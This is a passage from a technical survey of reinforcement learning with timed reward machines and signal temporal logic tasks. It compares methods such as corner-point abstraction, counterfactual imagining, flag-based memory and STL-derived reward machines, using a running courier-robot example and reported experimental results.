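Q((s,u,v),(d,a)) ← Q((s,u,v),(d,a)) + α[R + γ^(d+1) · max Q((s′,u′,v′),(d′,a′)) − Q((s,u,v),(d,a))],

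where the maximum is over all next choices (d′, a′), and the learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves. Ordinary Q-learning uses γ here. The exponent d + 1 is needed because the next choice comes d + 1 time units later.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for waiting 1 time unit, then takes an action with no reward and expects a return of 10 from its next state. With γ = 0.9, the new target is −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1. If the exponent were left at 1, the target would be 8, and the agent would underestimate how much waiting reduces its return.

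If M is the largest constant in any guard, each clock needs the values 0 to M and one more for "above M", so |X| clocks have (M + 2)^|X| combinations of values. For the courier with whole minutes, this is 16² = 256. Giving each clock its own largest constant reduces the number to 16 × 5 = 80. The same method with whole seconds gives 153,244 combinations, as many as with two tick counters, so clocks make the machine shorter to write but don't shrink the learning agent's table.

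Delays also need a limit. Waits longer than M don't satisfy any new guard, and Roy and colleagues prove that shortening them to M never lowers the return if waiting is always penalized and the return from each choice onwards is positive. A designer who rewards the robot for each minute on its charger breaks the penalty condition, because a longer wait then earns more.

The combined system has finitely many states and choices, so some policy that depends only on (s, u, v) is optimal. Q-learning finds such a policy if the agent tries every choice in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. In the experiments, Roy and colleagues multiply the rate by 0.999 after each episode, which makes the sum of the rates finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

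### When there is no best delay

Real-valued delays can earn more than whole-number ones, but there may be no best policy. In Roy and colleagues' example, the agent takes two actions and can wait for a time d before the first. If d is strictly between 0 and 1, it earns 5 for the first action and 7 for the second, and pays 1 per unit of waiting. With γ = 0.9, its return is

5 − (1 − 0.9^d) / (−ln 0.9) + 7 × 0.9^(1+d).

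If the agent doesn't wait at all, the first action earns −10 instead of 5. If it waits a full unit, the second earns −10 instead of 7. These are the best returns when the delay must be a multiple of a fixed step:

| Step | Best delay | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.28 |

The return approaches 5 + 7 × 0.9 = 11.3 as the delay shrinks but never reaches it, because there is no shortest positive delay. If the first guard included its endpoint, the agent could choose d = 0 and earn exactly 11.3. A timed game with the guard y > 3 has the same problem. In general, Roy and colleagues look for an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose expected return is at most ε below the limit.

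The table also shows the simpler of their two methods, uniform discretisation, which divides each time unit into equal steps. It is easy to apply, but the problem grows quickly as the steps get finer. If the courier's two clocks both run to 14 minutes in steps of a tenth of a minute, they have 142² = 20,164 combinations of values, and the agent chooses among 141 delays instead of 15.

### The corner-point abstraction

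The second method uses regions, which are groups of clock values that no guard can distinguish. The corners of a region are the whole-number points on its boundary. For example, the clock values x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 lie in a triangular region with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Researchers had already used corners to find the runs of weighted timed automata with the lowest total weight, and Roy and colleagues adapt this idea to discounted rewards and learning.

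The agent's state holds a region and one of its corners instead of exact clock values. The agent chooses a whole-number delay and a second number that selects one of the regions touching the new corner. This lets it distinguish between waiting exactly 3 minutes, slightly less and slightly more. In the example above, it can choose to wait "slightly more than 0". The algorithm calculates the reward as if the delay were exactly 0, which gives 11.3. To use the learned policy, a program replaces "slightly more than 0" with a small real delay, such as 0.001, and the return is just under 11.3.

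Corners are enough if discounting has little effect over the whole run. If γ = e^(−λ), the discount at time t is e^(−λt), which is close to 1 − λt when λt is small. The return is then almost a linear function of the times at which the agent makes its choices, and a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner.

Because it rests on this argument, the theorem requires an upper limit on the number of steps and a discount factor γ close enough to 1. For every ε, there is some γ below 1 for which Q-learning on the corner-point abstraction finds an ε-optimal policy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an ε-optimal policy for a γ that the designer has already chosen.

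The proof gives an idea of which discount factors are safe. For a transition reward of 1 received by time T, the error of the linear approximation is at most λ²T²/2. If the courier's mission lasts 24 minutes, this bound is below 0.0003 with γ = 0.999 per minute. With γ = 0.999 per second, T is 1,440 and the bound is about 1, as large as the reward itself. The bound for waiting costs is looser.

The courier would gain little from this method. The guards on its rewarded transitions all include their endpoints, so the robot can leave the bay after exactly 3 minutes. The method helps more when a reward requires a strict inequality or when several events must fit into a narrow window.

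### Learning from waits that never happened

Delay actions give the agent many more choices to try. Roy and colleagues reduce the trial and error this requires with counterfactual imagining, a technique from untimed reward machines. After each real step, the program computes what would have happened if the reward machine had been in another state, and it updates the estimates for those cases too. The timed version also varies the clock values and the delay.

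Suppose the courier waits 1 minute in the bay and then takes another minute to move out. Clock y reads 2, so the machine returns to "carrying" and gives no reward. The program has access to the machine's guards, so it can calculate that a 2-minute wait would have made y equal to 3 and earned the reward for disinfecting. It also updates the estimate for the 2-minute wait, which the courier has never tried.

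To limit the number of imagined cases, the program considers only delays that satisfy a guard and clock values close to the real ones. In the experiments, it keeps the 15 highest-reward cases for each real step. This selection could bias the estimates when actions have random outcomes, because a case may make the top 15 only when its outcome is good.

Imagining other delays also works only if the environment doesn't change during a wait, because the program reuses the observed next state for every delay. If someone blocked the corridor during the extra minute, the imagined experience would be wrong.

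### Taxi and Frozen Lake

Roy and colleagues tested their algorithms in two standard simulated environments. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Frozen Lake, which has 64 states, the agent must visit three goals in order while avoiding ten holes. Each action there has its intended effect with probability 0.8. The agents learned for at most 300,000 steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, and the results are averages over ten runs.

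Counterfactual imagining gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in both environments, with whole-number clocks and with corner points. Training took between 35 seconds and 6 minutes. The agents visited only a small part of the combined state space:

| Environment and machine | Whole-number clocks: possible states | Visited | Corner points: possible states | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
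| Taxi, 6-state machine | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, 5-state machine | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first 4-state machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second 4-state machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Roy and colleagues explain the gap by saying that no policy can reach most possible states. That is plausible, since many combinations of clock values never occur. However, the counts don't show whether the agent couldn't reach a state or never tried it.

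Roy and colleagues also compared the different treatments of time and found that corner points often gave higher returns when the task required substantial delays. But a higher return can be misleading, as an introductory Taxi example in the paper's first version shows. The taxi should drive slowly because of heavy traffic. The penalty for waiting is 30 per time unit, and the penalty for a move is 10 if x > 1 and 50 otherwise, where x is the time since the previous move. A move already takes 1 unit, so any wait, however short, makes x greater than 1 and reduces the move's penalty to 10.

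With whole-number clocks, the shortest wait is 1 unit, so a slow move incurs a penalty of 30 + 10 = 40 and the taxi travels at half speed. With real-valued clocks, the taxi can wait for a thousandth of a unit, which keeps the penalty just above 10 and lets it travel at almost full speed. It can also make twelve "slow" moves before the pick-up deadline at y = 14, instead of six. The higher return comes largely from a loophole in the rule, which the designer could close by changing the guard to x ≥ 2.

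The comparison with untimed reward machines is hard to interpret for another reason. The agent with the untimed machine had neither clocks nor delay actions, so we can't tell from its lower return which of the two it needed. A fairer comparison would give that agent a machine that counts time steps and an action for standing still. Roy and colleagues also had no outside baseline, because they consider their formalism too new to have a direct competitor.

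All the learning is tabular, so handling a robot with a continuous position and battery charge would require rounding those values or using a neural network. The next section covers how Bozkurt and colleagues build reward machines for continuous signals like these from STL formulas.

### Learning from pass-or-fail monitors

Earlier work on timed tasks started from a logical formula. A program translated the formula into an automaton, which acted as a monitor and rewarded the agent for satisfying the formula.

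Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task much like the courier's. A robot in a grid must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units, and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 units. At the end it receives a reward of 100 for success or −10 for failure. The robot isn't told where the regions are, so the program first infers an MITL formula from successful and failed runs. It looks for a formula that separates the two kinds of run well and that few arbitrary runs would satisfy. The program then turns the formula into an automaton with whole-number clocks, and the robot learns from its position, the automaton's location and the clock values.

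This made the state space larger but reduced the experience the robot needed by up to a factor of ten, since its position alone doesn't determine whether it has stayed in the green region long enough. Xu and Topcu also reused the learned estimates for a similar task with a 5-unit stay and different regions, which reduced the experience needed for that task by up to another factor of ten.

In *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Dole, Gupta and colleagues used duration calculus, a logic that can refer to the total time a condition holds. They did so because writing rewards by hand is tedious and error-prone, especially for real-time systems. They translated parts of the logic into variants of timed automata. Later work applied duration calculus to learning to control cardiac pacemakers.

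A recent MITL approach also covers agents that can't observe their exact state. In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in a 10 × 10 grid to visit one cell between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30. The robot observed its true cell with probability 0.9 and a neighbouring cell otherwise, and its moves sometimes went sideways. It received a reward of 100 for making both visits on time and nothing otherwise. The trained robot succeeded in about 90% of trials.

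Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automaton has a single global clock. It can therefore express the courier's limit of 14 minutes from the start but not its limit of 10 minutes from collection. The clock also doesn't match their formula, G F[10,15] *a* ∧ G F[25,30] *b*, which by their definition requires a visit to *a* between 10 and 15 steps after every moment. The task they trained on is F[10,15] *a* ∧ F[25,30] *b*, with both windows measured from the start.

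Rewarding only complete success can make a long task hard to learn. Roy and colleagues tested this in the Taxi environment on a task with three time limits. The agent must pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green location within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. The agent didn't reliably learn to meet all three limits when a monitor gave a reward of 1 for the complete task and 0 otherwise, but it did when it received intermediate rewards for each limit.

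Both versions used the same clocks and guards, and such a monitor is a timed reward machine with a single reward. The test therefore shows the benefit of staged rewards, which untimed machines can also give. The main experiments set every initial Q-value to 10. If this test did the same, the agent with the monitor had to correct estimates ten times the highest return it could earn.

Staged rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the courier earned 120 for disinfecting and 100 for delivering on time. A careful policy that disinfects in every run but delivers on time in only 60% of them earns 180 on average. A faster policy that disinfects in 80% of runs, and always delivers on time after disinfecting, earns 176. The agent would choose the careful policy, although the faster one completes the whole task more often.

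### Do the clocks add expressive power?

Roy and colleagues describe untimed reward machines as a strict subclass of timed ones. With whole-number clocks, this holds only if the untimed machine gets no input while time passes. If it reads a tick event at every time unit, a designer can replace each state of the timed machine with one copy for each combination of clock values, where each clock's value is 0 to M or "above M". On a tick, the new machine moves to the copy with every clock advanced by 1, up to "above M", and gives the reward for waiting. On any other event, it follows the transition whose guard the clock values satisfy. A timed machine with |U| states becomes an untimed one with at most |U| · (M + 2)^|X| states. It follows the same transitions and gives the same rewards, except for the rule that a wait doesn't discount the reward for the next action.

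The courier's machine has four states in which the task is unfinished. If time is counted in whole minutes, these become at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 states, or 320 if each clock has its own largest constant. With whole seconds and separate constants, they become 612,976. Such a machine would be impractical to write by hand, and changing a deadline from 10 minutes to 11 would mean regenerating it instead of editing one guard.

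With whole-number time, timed reward machines have two practical advantages over untimed ones. They are much more compact, and the agent can choose a long wait in a single decision. The second advantage doesn't depend on clocks, because an agent with an untimed machine could also choose "stand still for 179 ticks", as long as the machine still read every tick.

Timed reward machines are more expressive than untimed ones when time is real-valued, because no fixed tick can represent every possible delay. For a short task, the practical gain may still be small. In the example with a limit of 11.3, an agent using a tick of 0.01 earns 11.28.

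### Actions with random durations

In a timed reward machine, the agent chooses how long to wait, but every action takes exactly 1 unit of time. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025) instead covers actions that take a random amount of time, which the agent can't choose. In one example, a vehicle takes medical supplies from a depot to a hospital. The time it needs to cross each junction is random, and the average can change once the supplies are on board, because emergency deliveries get priority.

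Their machine specifies rewards and, for each of its states, the rate λ at which each action finishes. The action finishes within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so its average duration is 1/λ. Because this distribution is exponential, an action that has already lasted 5 minutes has the same expected remaining time as one that has just begun, so the agent's state doesn't need clock values. The discount at time t is e^(−βt). An agent that knows λ can use the average discount, λ/(β + λ), in its updates instead of the discount for the duration it observed. This removes some of the randomness and speeds up learning.

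Falah and colleagues also use counterfactual experiences, but vary only the machine's state. This method learned better than plain Q-learning in all four simulated tasks. It did about as well when the agent had to estimate the rates from observed durations as when the agent already knew them.

Falah and colleagues add reward shaping, which gives intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. In outline, each machine state u gets a value φ(u) that is higher when the agent is closer to finishing. A step that lasts a time t and moves the machine from u to u′ earns an extra e^(−βt)φ(u′) − φ(u). In the discounted sum of these extras over a run, the value gained on entering each state cancels the value lost on leaving it, so the total depends only on the start, provided φ is 0 at the end. The same cancellation would work in a timed reward machine if the extra reward were γ^(d+1)φ(u′) −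 φ(u). This would avoid the problem with the careful courier, whose rewards for disinfecting were too large. Shaping sped up learning in most of their tasks, and in one task every method performed poorly without it.

Continuous-time reward machines have no guards, so they can't give a reward for a delivery within 10 minutes and withhold it for a later one. Their exponential distributions also fit some durations badly. The courier's drive to the bay takes between 1 and 2 minutes, but an exponential distribution with an average of 1.5 minutes puts 49% of drives below 1 minute and 26% above 2.

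The courier needs both random durations and deadlines. Roy and colleagues suggest continuous-time models as a next step for timed reward machines. Until then, a designer can divide each drive into short moves that sometimes fail, as moves do in Frozen Lake, which makes the number of moves, and therefore the total driving time, random.

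## Can an agent learn a signal temporal logic task without a model?

A designer has to write a timed reward machine and its rewards by hand, and the learning algorithms for it store their estimates in a table. STL formulas describe continuous quantities such as position and charge, and their robustness could serve as a reward because it is higher for better runs. It would have to be adapted first, because it depends on the whole run, and standard reinforcement learning assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action.

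### Why the current state is not enough

A reward based only on the robot's place, the time and its action can't be right in every run of the earlier bay visit, F[0,5] G[0,3] (1 − d ≥ 0), with one sample a minute. Suppose that in two runs the robot is half a metre from the bay at minute 6 and then drives away. In the first run it arrived at minute 3, so it has completed a valid stay. In the second it arrived at minute 5, which was the last permitted start, so leaving at minute 6 makes the task impossible.

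If the agent receives the robustness as a single reward at the end, the total is correct, but the agent still can't tell at minute 6 which of the two runs it is in, so its estimate of the value of leaving averages the two cases. A single reward per run also gives little information about which of many actions was the mistake. The agent therefore needs to remember the relevant past and receive rewards often enough to learn from them.

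### Stored histories and flags

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave the agent a memory by extending its state to include the last τ states, where τ depends on the time limit of the inner formula. For the bay, the inner formula is G[0,3], so the agent needs the current sample and those from 1, 2 and 3 minutes ago, and τ is 4. A formula without nested temporal operators has τ = 1 and needs no extra memory.

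This makes each window's robustness a function of the extended state. However, Q-learning maximizes a sum of rewards, while F takes the value of the best window, so Aksaray and colleagues solve an approximation of the original problem. When outcomes are random, maximizing the sum can favor a policy that satisfies the task less often. If every complete window earned 1, a policy that completes six windows in half its runs and none in the rest would average 3, while a policy that completes exactly one window every time would average 1.

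*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the stored states with flags, one for each inner subformula. For the bay, a flag only has to count how many samples in a row have been close enough, up to the required number. If the inner formula is an "eventually", the flag can count down from the last time the condition held.

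The difference in size is enormous. Suppose the robot moves on a floor of 400 cells and, between samples, goes to one of four neighbouring cells or stays put:

| Sampling | States stored | Possible histories | Combinations of cell and flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| every minute | 4 | up to 50,000 | 1,600 |
| every 10 seconds | 19 | up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7,600 |
| every second | 181 | about 10¹²⁸ | 72,400 |

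A neural network can easily take 181 numbers as input without needing a table entry for every history, but it has to learn which of those numbers matter. Measuring robustness in time makes the history even longer. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds δ steps to the inner formula's horizon, so at one sample a second, checking for delays of up to 30 seconds would add 30 samples.

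Flags are small because they record how long a condition has held but not by what margin, so they suit an agent that maximizes the probability of success, not robustness. They also fit only formulas with two layers of temporal operators, such as F[0,5] G[0,3]. They don't fit G[0,24] F[0,5] G[0,3], which makes the robot return to the bay repeatedly, because it has three layers. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) applies flags to tasks that also have a cost to minimize, with the same two-layer restriction.

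*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) later tested stored histories, flags and a recurrent network on two-layer tasks for a simulated point moving in a plane. All three did well when tasks lasted 50 or 100 steps, but their success rates fell sharply as the tasks grew towards 1,000 steps. Flags stay compact, so the size of the memory can't be the whole explanation. The scarcity of useful rewards in long runs probably matters too.

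### A reward machine built from the formula

Bozkurt and colleagues build the memory and the rewards automatically from an STL formula. They translate the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton, which splits into copies that must all accept. They then turn this automaton into a reward machine. The translation uses pointwise semantics, so the machine checks the formula only at the agent's observations. The time between observations can vary, and the machine advances its clocks by the actual time elapsed.

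The machine's state is a list. Each entry has one clock value and a probability for every location of the automaton, and all the probabilities in the list add up to 1. After each observation, the machine updates the list by these rules:

- An inequality holds with a probability that depends on its margin, as if the measurement contained random noise. Near the limit, part of the probability follows the "true" transition and the rest follows the "false" one.
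- Where the automaton has a choice ("or"), the agent chooses, using an extra action that has no effect on the environment.
- Where the automaton splits into copies ("and"), the copies share the probability equally. A copy that resets its clock moves to a new entry.

The reward is a constant r times the total probability in accepting locations. The agent observes the list along with the environment's state, so the reward no longer depends on past information the agent can't see.

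Their worked example is close to the earlier rule about returning to a zone within 1 minute. The zone runs from 3 to 5 metres along a corridor (the units are added here), and the rule has to hold from some point onwards. Until the agent commits to that point, the automaton waits in a start location. After that, "watching" looks out for departures and "waiting" times a return. A return in time leads to "returned" and a late one to "too late". Only "watching" and "returned" are accepting. The probability of being in the zone is 0.5 at its edge and rises to 1 half a metre inside. With r = 0.1, four observations give:

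| Step | Position | Minutes since last observation | Probability of being in the zone | List after the update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | watching 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | watching 0.8; new entry, clock 0: waiting 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | watching 0.6; clock 0.9: waiting 0.1, returned 0.1; new entry, clock 0: waiting 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | watching 0.6; clock 1.2: returned 0.1, too late 0.1; clock 0.3: returned 0.2 | 0.09 |

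At step 1 the agent commits, which moves all the probability to "watching" wherever the robot is. At step 2 the robot is only 10 centimetres inside the zone, so 0.4 of the probability counts as outside. Half of that 0.4 stays in "watching" for later departures, and the other half starts a new entry that times the return. At step 3 the robot is exactly on the edge, so the waiting entry divides evenly between "returned" and "waiting", and another departure starts a third entry. By step 4 the robot is well inside the zone. The newer entry's clock reads 0.3, so all its probability moves to "returned". The older entry's clock reads 1.2, which is past the limit, so the 0.1 still waiting there is permanently lost.

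The list stores only what the open obligations require, but it can grow without limit because every observation outside the zone adds an entry. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries. The program discards any entry beyond that, which has the same effect as counting it as a failure. A courier that reports once a second and has a minute to return could fill the list before the minute is up. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest removing finished entries or storing ranges of clock values. For this rule, storing only the oldest open wait would be enough.

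With equal splitting, each observation outside the zone also halves the probability left in "watching", so after ten of them less than a thousandth is left. The agent would then lose almost no reward by ignoring later departures, although the formula treats all departures alike.

### What a maximal return guarantees

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. A run gets this return only if all its probability is in accepting locations at every step. "Waiting" is not an accepting location, so a robot that leaves the zone and always returns on time gets less than 1, even though it satisfies the formula. The guarantee is therefore no help for tasks that require the robot to leave and come back.

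Returns below 1 have no comparable guarantee. Suppose the rule must hold from the start, and the robot is observed outside once, comes back too late and then stays inside. The robot has violated the formula, but half the probability is still in "watching", so it keeps receiving half the reward.

The theory also uses two discount factors, 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere, so that time spent reaching acceptance reduces later rewards only slightly. With r = 0.01, a wait of 100 steps outside the accepting locations would reduce them by 1%. In the experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used 0.99 everywhere, so the same wait reduces later rewards by 63%. This favours policies that finish quickly over slower ones that may be more reliable.

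### Five simulated control tasks

The experiments use a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, the STL task concerns one horizontal position x, rescaled so that the same formula fits all five:

- reach x > 3 and later x < −3
- after being in either target region, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps
- always stay between −6 and 6.

Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and each agent trained for 400,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural-network policies. Bozkurt and colleagues compared their method with agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x and with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. At every step, these baselines received a reward equal to the robustness of the run up to that point. All results are averages over five training runs.

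Without the 30-step deadline, agents with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. They did better than the baselines in every environment except one of the arms, where the baselines were competitive. Adding the deadline made the baselines much worse, while agents with the reward machine still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version without the artificial noise had similar satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness, so the noise seems to encourage wider margins, as intended. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

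The agent with 500 past values could see the entire episode and still learned poorly, so its problem was not missing information. The new memory isn't much smaller either. With five locations, as in the worked example, a full list would hold 300 numbers, compared with 500 stored positions. The advantage must come from how the list organizes the past, from the rewards, or from both. The experiment can't separate the two because the baselines differed in both memory and reward. Testing an agent that has stored positions and the reward machine's rewards would help separate them.

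The program used the alternating timed automaton only for the 30-step deadline. It used ordinary automata for the order of the targets and the safety limits, which have no time bounds.

### Does STL have an automaton?

When Meng and colleagues write that STL lacks an automaton representation, they mean a different kind of automaton from the one in this construction. Learning methods for untimed temporal logic translate a formula into an automaton with a fixed number of states and no clocks. Such an automaton can't enforce a deadline when times are real-valued, so STL has no equivalent of that translation. But treating each inequality as a true-or-false proposition turns an STL formula into an MTL formula, and researchers have long translated such formulas into automata with clocks.

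Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because a finite automaton can count samples, as the flags do, if the sampling rate is fixed and the time limits are bounded. In practice, though, the automaton is either large or, like the one in Bozkurt and colleagues' method, needs a list of unlimited length. It also records only which inequalities hold, not their margins, so Bozkurt and colleagues had to add the margin through artificial noise.

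### Choosing the times in advance

Meng and colleagues avoid the automaton by choosing a time for each part of the task. Their method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization, breaks a formula into places to reach, places to stay and conditions to maintain, with variables for the times the formula leaves open. The courier could, for example, collect at minute 12, enter the bay at minute 13.5 and deliver at minute 20. Once the times are fixed, the task is a sequence of goals, and the agent can get a reward based on its distance to the current goal and another for each goal it completes. The agent's state also includes the time, the number of goals completed and flags for stays and safety conditions.

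A single policy learns to follow many different schedules. During training, the program tries random schedules, schedules with high learned value estimates, and schedules that scored well before. When the agent is used, the program picks the schedule with the highest estimate.

The method doesn't cover disjunction ("or") or formulas of the form G F, such as "keep returning to the bay". It also makes timing stricter than the formula requires. The program counts a goal only if the robot is there at the scheduled moment, so a robot scheduled to arrive at minute 20 gets no credit for arriving at 20.5, even if its deadline is minute 22. Meng and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which makes a fixed schedule less risky than it would be in a busy corridor. But when the robot must stay somewhere, the flag is too lenient, because it checks only the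 first and last moments of the stay. The distance reward and a final robustness reward discourage the robot from leaving in between.

Tests covered five simulated systems, with ten formulas for each. The method succeeded in 86% of cases with a quadrotor and 62% with a four-legged robot, while most of the alternatives stayed below 10%. On the simplest system, the point in a plane, it succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 84% for the alternative that used stored histories. The comparison favoured the alternatives, since each had ten attempts at every case and only the best counted, while the new method had one attempt.

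Removing parts of the method on the simplest system shows that the agent needs both memory and frequent rewards:

| Memory | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| time and flags | robustness only | 12% |
| none | robustness, safety penalty and distance | 11% |
| time only | robustness, safety penalty and distance | 48% |
| time and flags | robustness, safety penalty and distance | 85% |
| full method | all rewards | 89% |

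Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, fix even more in advance. Before training, a program computes a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path inside it satisfies the formula. The agent's state needs only the current time in addition to the robot's own state. If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward for being at x is

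k(r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖),

which is positive inside, negative outside and highest at the centre. The constant k sets the scale. The agent gets this reward at every step and needs no history, because the tube has already settled which bay visit to make and when.

This works for any STL formula, including those with "or", as long as the program can find a tube. But as with funnels, staying in the tube may require more force than the motors can deliver. The learned policy always respects the force limits, so it may leave the tube, and the guarantee then no longer applies. In a test with a cart and pole, the cart briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12, when the formula required it to be in a target region. Jagabathula and colleagues report that the run still satisfied the formula, which is possible because a tube can be narrower than the formula requires. They acknowledge that leaving the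 tube like this could cause a collision.

The reward for box-shaped tubes has another weakness, because it adds the margins across dimensions. With equal weights, a state that is 0.2 outside in one dimension and 0.5 inside in another earns a positive reward, even though it is outside the tube.

Computing the tubes for a wheeled robot, the cart and pole, and a spacecraft took 1 second to about 1 minute, and training took 15 minutes to an hour. The paper shows example runs but reports no success rates or repeated training runs. Its comparison with other learning methods is a checklist of features, so it doesn't show which method learns better.

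### Rewarding the stages of a task

A designer can also leave the timing open and reward each stage. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let the designer write an ordinary reward machine whose transitions depend on STL formulas. A monitor evaluates these formulas while the agent acts, and a transition can require their robustness to pass a given value. Several machines can run in parallel, and the agent then receives a weighted sum of their rewards.

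Their clearest use of timing is a formula that detects when an agent is stuck. A cart has to balance a pole while visiting region A on the left and then staying in region B on the right. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents learned to stay near A and collect 2 per step forever. A second machine therefore ended the episode if

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

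became true, meaning that the cart had stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Over ten training runs without this rule, some policies stayed at a total reward of about 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000. The formula can't become true before step 400 of the 500-step episode, so a stuck cart lost only the last part of its reward, but this was enough.

In the other comparison, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, the agent with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and plain PPO averaged 0.20, over five training runs each. The gain can't be credited to STL, because the event formulas are simple, such as "eventually have the key", and an untimed reward machine could give the same staged rewards. Plain PPO also failed on the smallest grid but did as well as the reward machine on the next size up, so the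 results vary a lot between training runs.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner get the stages from a temporal behaviour tree, which has STL formulas at its leaves. Its inner nodes combine subtasks, for example in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or as repetitions. A program derives rewards and a curriculum from the tree. The agent practises individual leaves first and moves on when it succeeds in at least 80% of recent episodes or its average robustness is high enough. It then practises larger parts of the tree, and finally the whole task. If progress stalls, the program returns the agent to the leaf with the lowest scores.

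They tested six tasks with 20 training runs each. Dense robustness rewards alone were enough for tasks such as "reach red, then blue", and the curriculum added nothing there. It helped when the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles:

| Method | Goal with obstacles, grid | Goal with hazards, continuous space |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% | 64% |
| Same rewards, no curriculum | 74% | 37% |
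| Earlier robustness reward, no curriculum | 74% | 0% |
| Best automaton-based method | 45% | 14% |

Success rates averaged 64% but varied widely between training runs. Eight of the 20 agents succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, and two never succeeded.

None of the test formulas contains a time interval, so the only time limit is the length of the episode, and the experiments don't show whether the method can learn deadlines. In such a tree, a deadline can also be measured from the wrong moment. Suppose a sequence node combines "collect within 14 minutes" with "deliver within 10 minutes". The score uses the most favourable division of the run between the two tasks. A courier that collects at minute 2 and delivers at minute 20 therefore passes, because dividing the run at minute 14 puts delivery 6 minutes into the second part, even though it comes 18 minutes after collection. To limit the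 time between the two events, the designer would have to put both in a single STL leaf or force the division to occur at collection.

The reward gives a lower bound on the probability of success. A run's net score is its final scaled robustness minus any safety penalties. This score is never positive for a failed run, so the success probability is at least the average net score divided by the highest possible one. If the highest possible score is 2 and a policy averages 1, at least half its runs succeed. The bound is often loose. With the same maximum, it is only 5% for a policy that always succeeds with a net score of 0.1.

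As with Bozkurt and colleagues, the training didn't quite match the theory, because PPO maximized a return with a discount factor of 0.995 while the shaping formula used 1. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner made the two equal, success on their hardest task, the continuous one with hazards, fell from 64% to 0%.

### Which results can be compared?

| Method | What it needs besides the signals | Accepted formulas | Main evidence |
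|---|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues | a formula and a limit on the list | all of STL, read only at observations | satisfaction rates at or near 1 in five environments |
| Meng and colleagues | a formula with bounded times | no "or", no G F | 86% for a quadrotor, 62% for a four-legged robot |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | a tube computed before training | all of STL, over a fixed period | example runs for three systems |
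| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | a hand-written reward machine | any STL event, preferably short | ten of ten runs escape a poor policy |
| Krsmanović and Finkbeiner | a tree of subtasks | STL leaves, tested without time intervals | 85% and 64% on tasks with obstacles |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because none of the five papers tests its method against those of the other four. Within each paper, the learning methods were tested on the same tasks, except in Jagabathula and colleagues' checklist. Only Meng and colleagues ran published methods for both stored histories and flags, so their paper has the best evidence on how the early approaches compare with a newer one.

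Three of the papers use a cart with a pole, but the tasks differ. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues end the episode if the pole falls. Bozkurt and colleagues remove that rule and score only the cart's position, so their agent can let the pole fall. Jagabathula and colleagues start with the pole hanging down. Their agent has 5 seconds to swing the pole upright, and then has to move the cart to two regions at set times.

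## Do timing guarantees survive imperfect clocks, sampling and sensing?

Most of the proofs and controllers so far assume that clocks run at exactly rate 1, that a controller acts at exactly the chosen moment, and that the program receives the true signal. No real machine meets these assumptions. A clock that runs fast by 1 part in 10,000 barely matters, because it is off by only 0.06 seconds at the end of the courier's 10-minute limit, but other errors accumulate until the guarantee fails.

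### Clock errors that accumulate

Suppose a cart sprays disinfectant in the bay, and a courier passes through after each spray. Clock x measures the time since the courier's last pass, and clock y the time since the last spray.

- The courier passes when x ≤ 2 minutes, which resets x.
- The cart sprays when y ≥ 2 minutes, which resets y.
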